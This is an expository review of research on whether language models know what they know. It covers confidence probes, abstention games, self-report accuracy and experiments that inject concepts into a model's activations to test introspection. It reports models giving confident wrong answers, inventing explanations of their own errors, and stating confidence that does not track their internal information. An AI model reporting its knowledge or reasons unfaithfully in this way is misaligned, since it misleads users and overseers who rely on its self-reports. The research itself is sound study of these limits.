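A probe may be able to detect from a model's internal activity that an answer is probably wrong, while the model gives the answer anyway because nothing connects that activity to its choice of words. Information can also affect a model's behaviour without affecting its reports about what it knows. Gemma 2 2B's unknown-entity feature strongly controlled whether the model declined a question, but hardly changed its reply when researchers asked whether it was sure it knew the name. Even an accurate report does not show what produced it. A model that says it knows nothing about last week's news may only be repeating a sentence from post-training.

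### Predicting whether it knows an answer

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), an influential early study of the first question, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. They called this prediction P(IK), for "probability that I know". For each training question, the model produced 30 answers. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". Training on these labels pushes the prediction towards 20/30, the model's actual success rate.

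The prediction came from a "value head", an extra output that reads the model's internal vectors and is separate from the outputs for words. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to state a percentage in words, but this helped less than they had hoped on new kinds of question. The value head shows that the vectors contain information about what the model can answer, but not that the model used this information before the researchers added the extra output. Some of the information may concern which questions are hard for every model.

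Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that such information is too weak to eliminate errors. They argue that newer models make fewer factual errors mainly because they have learned more facts, and have improved much less at recognising which questions they can answer correctly. Good calibration can hide this weakness. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and always reports 60 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

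In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 70 to 85 per cent of the time. They simulated a model at the low end of this range, 71 per cent, that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. To cut its errors to 5 per cent by abstaining, it would have to withhold 52 per cent of its right answers. A model at 85 per cent would still have to withhold about 28 per cent.

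Yona and colleagues suspect that even a model's internal activity often lacks the information needed to do better. The better probes built by Obeso and colleagues scored above this range, especially on short trivia answers, which is evidence against a strong version of this claim. But trivia questions are mostly about well-known things, and Yona and colleagues are concerned with rare ones. They also cite several studies in which probes for truth worked poorly on material unlike their training data.

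### Tests that do not rely on self-report

Animals can't tell researchers how sure they are, so psychologists let them skip difficult trials and observe which ones they skip. Ackerman (2025) adapted this method in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers each question or passes it to a teammate, aiming for as many correct team answers as possible. The prompt includes the teammate's results on earlier questions. A model that can tell what it knows should answer the questions it would get right and pass the others to its teammate.

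Ackerman had already asked each model the same questions outside the game, so he could compare its decisions with its ability. He also controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as a question's topic and length. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the remaining correlation between answering a question correctly outside the game and choosing to answer it in the game never exceeded 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for about 9 per cent of the remaining variation in the decisions.

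A model's earlier answer is a crude measure of its confidence, because a lucky guess counts as knowledge. For models that reveal their token probabilities, Ackerman used the entropy of the answer instead. The best correlation then rose to nearly 0.5, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Newer models generally did better on both measures.

Visible signs of difficulty often influenced the models' decisions about whether to answer as much as their own uncertainty did, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Several models passed on questions with numerical answers, even though they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the team more accurate than its better member, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. OpenAI's models nearly always answered more questions themselves than they should have, which suggests that a tendency learned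 in post-training can override whatever information a model has.

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The prompt says that the model's previous answer was wrong, without showing it, and asks for a different one. In a control version, the prompt says only that the answer was lost and asks the model to choose again. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have. Random guessing, deliberately implausible choices and added randomness could each produce some changes, but none explained the results of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini on both multiple-choice sets.

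Other tests also find real but limited effects. GPT-4o's decisions to abstain follow its confidence, as an earlier section described. Liu and colleagues report in their survey that leading models predict their own success on tasks better than chance. However, the predictions don't improve as a task becomes familiar, and reasoning models are no better at making them. The survey also describes a probe that reads a model's internal activity and improves its decisions about when to use tools, so the model already had useful information that it wasn't fully using.

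### What models report about their knowledge

A model's claims about its knowledge can look more accurate than they are. When Park and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash whether it knew the answers to trivia questions, its claims matched its results 91 per cent of the time, the highest rate among three commercial models. But it claimed to know 96 per cent of the answers and got 93 per cent right, so its claims and results would usually have matched by chance. Its d′type2, which measures how well the claims separate right answers from wrong ones, was only 0.68, the lowest of the three.

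Models lose some information about their confidence when they put it into words. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and more than 75 per cent of the ratings fell on three values. A scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative ratings. They also compare studies of how efficiently models monitor themselves, where a score of 1 means that a model's confidence is as informative as its performance would predict. Scores based on token probabilities ranged from about 0.85 to 1.05, and those based on stated confidence from about 0.62 to 0.92. The studies used different models, so the gap may be only partly due to putting confidence into words.

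A model's report about itself should also be better than one an outsider could give. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises two studies with opposite results. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared their answers with the probabilities they assigned to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), any apparent advantage came largely from similarity between models.

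*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) similarly found that models' descriptions of their own behaviour fit other models about as well as they fit the models that wrote them. Such a description may therefore be a generic account of language models written in the first person.

Yona and colleagues propose that a model should at least report its uncertainty *faithfully*. It should hedge if it would give a different answer when asked again, and may sound confident otherwise. A model can do this without being able to check whether the answer is true, which makes the goal more realistic than eliminating errors. Faithful reporting would help with an invented term that a model defines differently each time, but not with the 104 invented package names that five different models all produced, if each model reliably repeats them. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and think that only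 more knowledge can correct them. An agent that is confident in an invented package also has no reason to look it up.

Training a model to hedge could also produce a convincing imitation of metacognition. Yona and colleagues warn that a model might learn to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name, without using any information about its own state.

### Inserting a concept into a model

To test whether a report depends on an internal state, researchers can change that state and see whether the report changes too. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models:

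1. He recorded a model's internal vector when the prompt asked about a word such as "dust", and subtracted the average vector for other words.
2. He told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on some trials.
3. He added the "dust" vector to the residual stream while asking whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.

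A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, named the right concept and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes replies in which the model might have written "dust" because of the injection and then inferred the injection from its own words.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, neither model reported one, so their false-alarm rate was probably below 3 per cent. The injections also did not make Opus 4.1 say "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no". Lindsey concludes that the models have some ability to report their internal states but usually fail to. He adds that they may invent details, such as how an injected thought "feels".

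Another of Lindsey's experiments bears on how models notice a wrong emoji. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. When he also injected the "bread" vector into the model's activity before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. It had evidently used its earlier internal activity as well as the text.

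A large model might therefore be able to distinguish a unicorn emoji it printed from one a researcher planted. This would complicate the earlier account, in which a model detects its mistake just by rereading it. The planted-emoji test proposed there would show how much each source of information contributes.

### Noticing a change without identifying it

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment on two large open-weight models with 821 concepts. The table shows the best results at any layer, counting only coherent replies. The two columns of results can come from different layers.

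| Model | Reported an injection | Named the right concept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 53.9% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% |

Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so the true false-alarm rates could still be several per cent.

The models' wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. "Apple" made up 75 per cent of Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common one. If the models could partly identify the injected concept, their mistakes should tend to resemble it, as people searching for the word "sampan" think of "barge". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

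A second experiment supports this. The researchers replaced the model's opening "Ok" with the name of the concept they were about to inject. At one layer, this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6.1 to 23.8 per cent, but its rate of reporting an injection rose by no more than 11.4 percentage points at any layer.

Some of the "yes" answers were not reports of an internal state. At many layers, the models were just as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection. Even at one of the better layers, an injected Qwen said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made such false claims, so the effect did not disappear, but the raw detection rates probably overstate it.

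The models may also detect more than they report. Lederman and Mahowald used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in the middle layers in trials where the models denied an injection. The ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but it fell again in the last layers. In these trials, the answer may be yes to the first of the three questions and no to the third.

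In another attempt to repeat Lindsey's experiment on Llama 3.1 405B, none of 400 injections produced a coherent reply that reported the injection and named the concept. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) recommends that researchers who find no effect state how large an effect their data allow. By a standard calculation, a true success rate above about 0.75 per cent is unlikely under the conditions tested, given no successes in 400 trials.

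But those conditions were narrow. The attempt used two concepts and a compressed version of the model, and injected them only at later layers, while Lederman and Mahowald had their best results with Llama when they injected concepts much earlier. It also counted only complete successes, so a model that detected an injection but wrongly guessed "apple" would have failed. The two results are compatible, but they show that the effect depends heavily on the model, the layer and the scoring.

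People also invent explanations for what goes on in their own minds. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory, much as an outside observer would. The generic self-descriptions in *Strangers to Themselves* fit this account well.

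Claude Sonnet 4's explanation that it had trouble displaying emojis may be another example. A reasonable observer might have guessed the same, but the actual problem was that no seahorse emoji exists. A model's own account of why it made such an error is therefore weak evidence of the cause.

### Whether the reports concern internal states

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that even successful detection doesn't establish introspection. In Lindsey's design, "my activity was altered" and "something here is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. This made the input unusual without directly altering the model's internal activity.

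Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected many real injections and rarely reported one on normal trials, but they often reported an injection after a strange prompt. When the researchers let them choose between "injection", "manipulated prompt" and "neither", Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose "neither". The models seem to have been responding to unusual conditions in general.

Singh and colleagues could not test Claude in this way. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude models could copy a sentence correctly while also naming a concept he had injected as they read it, so they do not always confuse injections with text. Some small open-weight models, however, may only appear to detect injections. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injections made such models more likely to answer "yes" in general, even when asked whether people can breathe underwater without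 equipment.

Training can greatly improve models' detection of injected concepts. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), models fine-tuned by Rivera and Africa detected up to 95.5 per cent of injections and named 71.2 per cent of the concepts, without false alarms. The test concepts were not in the training data. The improvement could mean that models have an ability they rarely use, or that training gave them a new mechanism for this one task.

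*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identified components inside a model that affect whether it reports an injection and which position in the text it names, even though the text stays the same. This is good evidence that the reports depend on internal activity. Singh and colleagues would still ask whether the model represents that activity *as its own*. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number passed a threshold. Such a rule might be highly accurate without being introspective.

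### Self-knowledge or familiarity with a name

The same dispute arises over the signals models use to recognise names. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that known-entity features are a form of self-knowledge, because they represent what the model can recall. On this view, when Claude declines to answer a question about Michael Batkin, it is acting on information about its own knowledge.

A sceptic can reply that the model only detects an unfamiliar name, which is a fact about the input. Claude's mistake about Andrej Karpathy's papers supports this reply, since the name was familiar but the fact was missing. A result from Singh and colleagues also supports it. They re-examined a study of how models handle statements that contradict what they have learned, such as "the capital of France is Rome". The study asked models to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly they internally represented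 each competing claim. The models were right 42 to 54 per cent of the time. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input vectors for just the names, such as "France" and "Rome", and the classifiers were right 50 to 57 per cent of the time. They suspect that the classifiers picked up how common each name is.

A name can be familiar to one model and new to another, so a familiarity signal carries information about what a particular model has read, not only about the input. The sceptic's stronger point is that the model need not represent this as information about itself.

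Researchers debated metacognition in animals before they debated it in language models. In 2001, Robert Hampton showed monkeys a picture and, after a delay, let them choose between taking a memory test and skipping it for a less attractive reward. The monkeys did better on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take. When Hampton showed no picture, they skipped the test more often. A question about a nonexistent entity resembles a trial without a picture, because there is nothing to remember and the right response is to decline.

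The philosopher Peter Carruthers objected that such results do not require an animal to think about its own mind. A weak memory could make a monkey skip the test without the monkey thinking that its memory is weak. Singh and colleagues note that progress in the debate required evidence from the brain as well as from behaviour. Steyvers and Peters describe experiments in which rats wait longer for a reward after decisions they have more reason to be confident about, a pattern that matches people's stated confidence. Carruthers's objection applies here too, since a rat's waiting time shows only that it uses information about its decision.

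An experiment could separate a model's familiarity with a name from its knowledge of a fact about the person. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same thousand invented names, each appearing equally often. One copy would learn the birthplaces of half the people, and the other copy would learn the birthplaces of the other half. Each copy's training data would replace the missing birthplaces with sentences of similar length that don't reveal where the person was born. Researchers would then ask both copies where each person was born, with the option to decline.

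If each copy declined equally often for both halves, its refusals would depend on the familiarity of the name. They would depend on information about the fact if the copy declined mainly when it had not learned the birthplace. The second result would refute the simplest version of the sceptic's view, but Carruthers's objection would remain, because the copy might just be declining when no answer had a high probability.

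To answer that objection, researchers would have to find a component that, when disabled, leaves the model's answers just as accurate but makes it unable to judge which answers it knows. Known-entity features do not fit this description well. In Gemma 2 2B, turning up the unknown-entity feature also reduced the attention that retrieves facts, so the feature is part of the answering process too. When Park and colleagues applied only the largest 10 per cent of the parameter changes from their training, the small Qwen model's d′type2 rose from 0.20 to 0.75, about three quarters of the full improvement. A fairly small part of the network may therefore matter most for such judgments, but they have not isolated it.

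Psychologists apply a looser standard to people. They count the feeling of knowing as metacognition, even though Schwartz and Metcalfe found that it depends on how familiar the cue is and not on how easily the answer can be retrieved. By that standard, a familiarity signal that makes a model decline a question also counts as metacognition. Singh and colleagues accept that there is a weaker, inferential kind of introspection, but they object to the stronger claim that models have a dedicated ability to inspect their own internal states.

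A model that judges only by familiarity may accept nonexistent entities with familiar parts, such as the seahorse emoji. Being able to check for the particular fact would give it a way to reject them.

### How far the comparison with human memory holds

Like people, models are often overconfident, can mistake familiarity for knowledge, and fill gaps with plausible details. Steyvers and Peters note that researchers often measure a model's confidence by asking it the same question several times and checking whether its answers are consistent. This resembles Koriat's proposal that people feel more certain when the answers that come to mind agree. But similar behaviour can have different causes, and models also learn from text in which people describe their doubts, guesses and false memories.

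Models and people differ more in how they store information. What a model learned in training is spread across parameters that normally stay fixed during use. Ackerman points out that models have no equivalent of the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps people recall facts and imagine their own future behaviour. He speculates that this may explain why the models in his games judged their factual knowledge no better than their reasoning ability, whereas people seem to be better at judging what facts they know.

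People can also remember where they learned something. Someone who believes in a seahorse emoji may recall that the idea came from a joke in a group chat, and so doubt it. Park and colleagues suggest that models may need a richer memory system like this to reach human-level metacognition. Pretraining keeps no record of when or where a model learned something, so a model that explains where it learned about the seahorse emoji may well be inventing the explanation too.

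Models also seem worse than people at learning from their own record. Liu and colleagues report that GPT models largely failed to predict what they would later remember, a judgment psychologists routinely ask people to make while they study material. In another study they describe, people could adjust their confidence after seeing how well they had done, but models struggled to. Both results come from particular models and tasks, and newer models may do better.

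The comparison is weakest for feelings. Nobody has demonstrated that a language model experiences anything like a tip-of-the-tongue state or a feeling of knowing, and Lindsey explicitly leaves open whether models experience anything. A model may write that a word is on the tip of its tongue because people often write this when they can't recall a word. Researchers can test whether that sentence predicts a correct answer later, as it sometimes does in people, but the result would not show whether the model felt anything.
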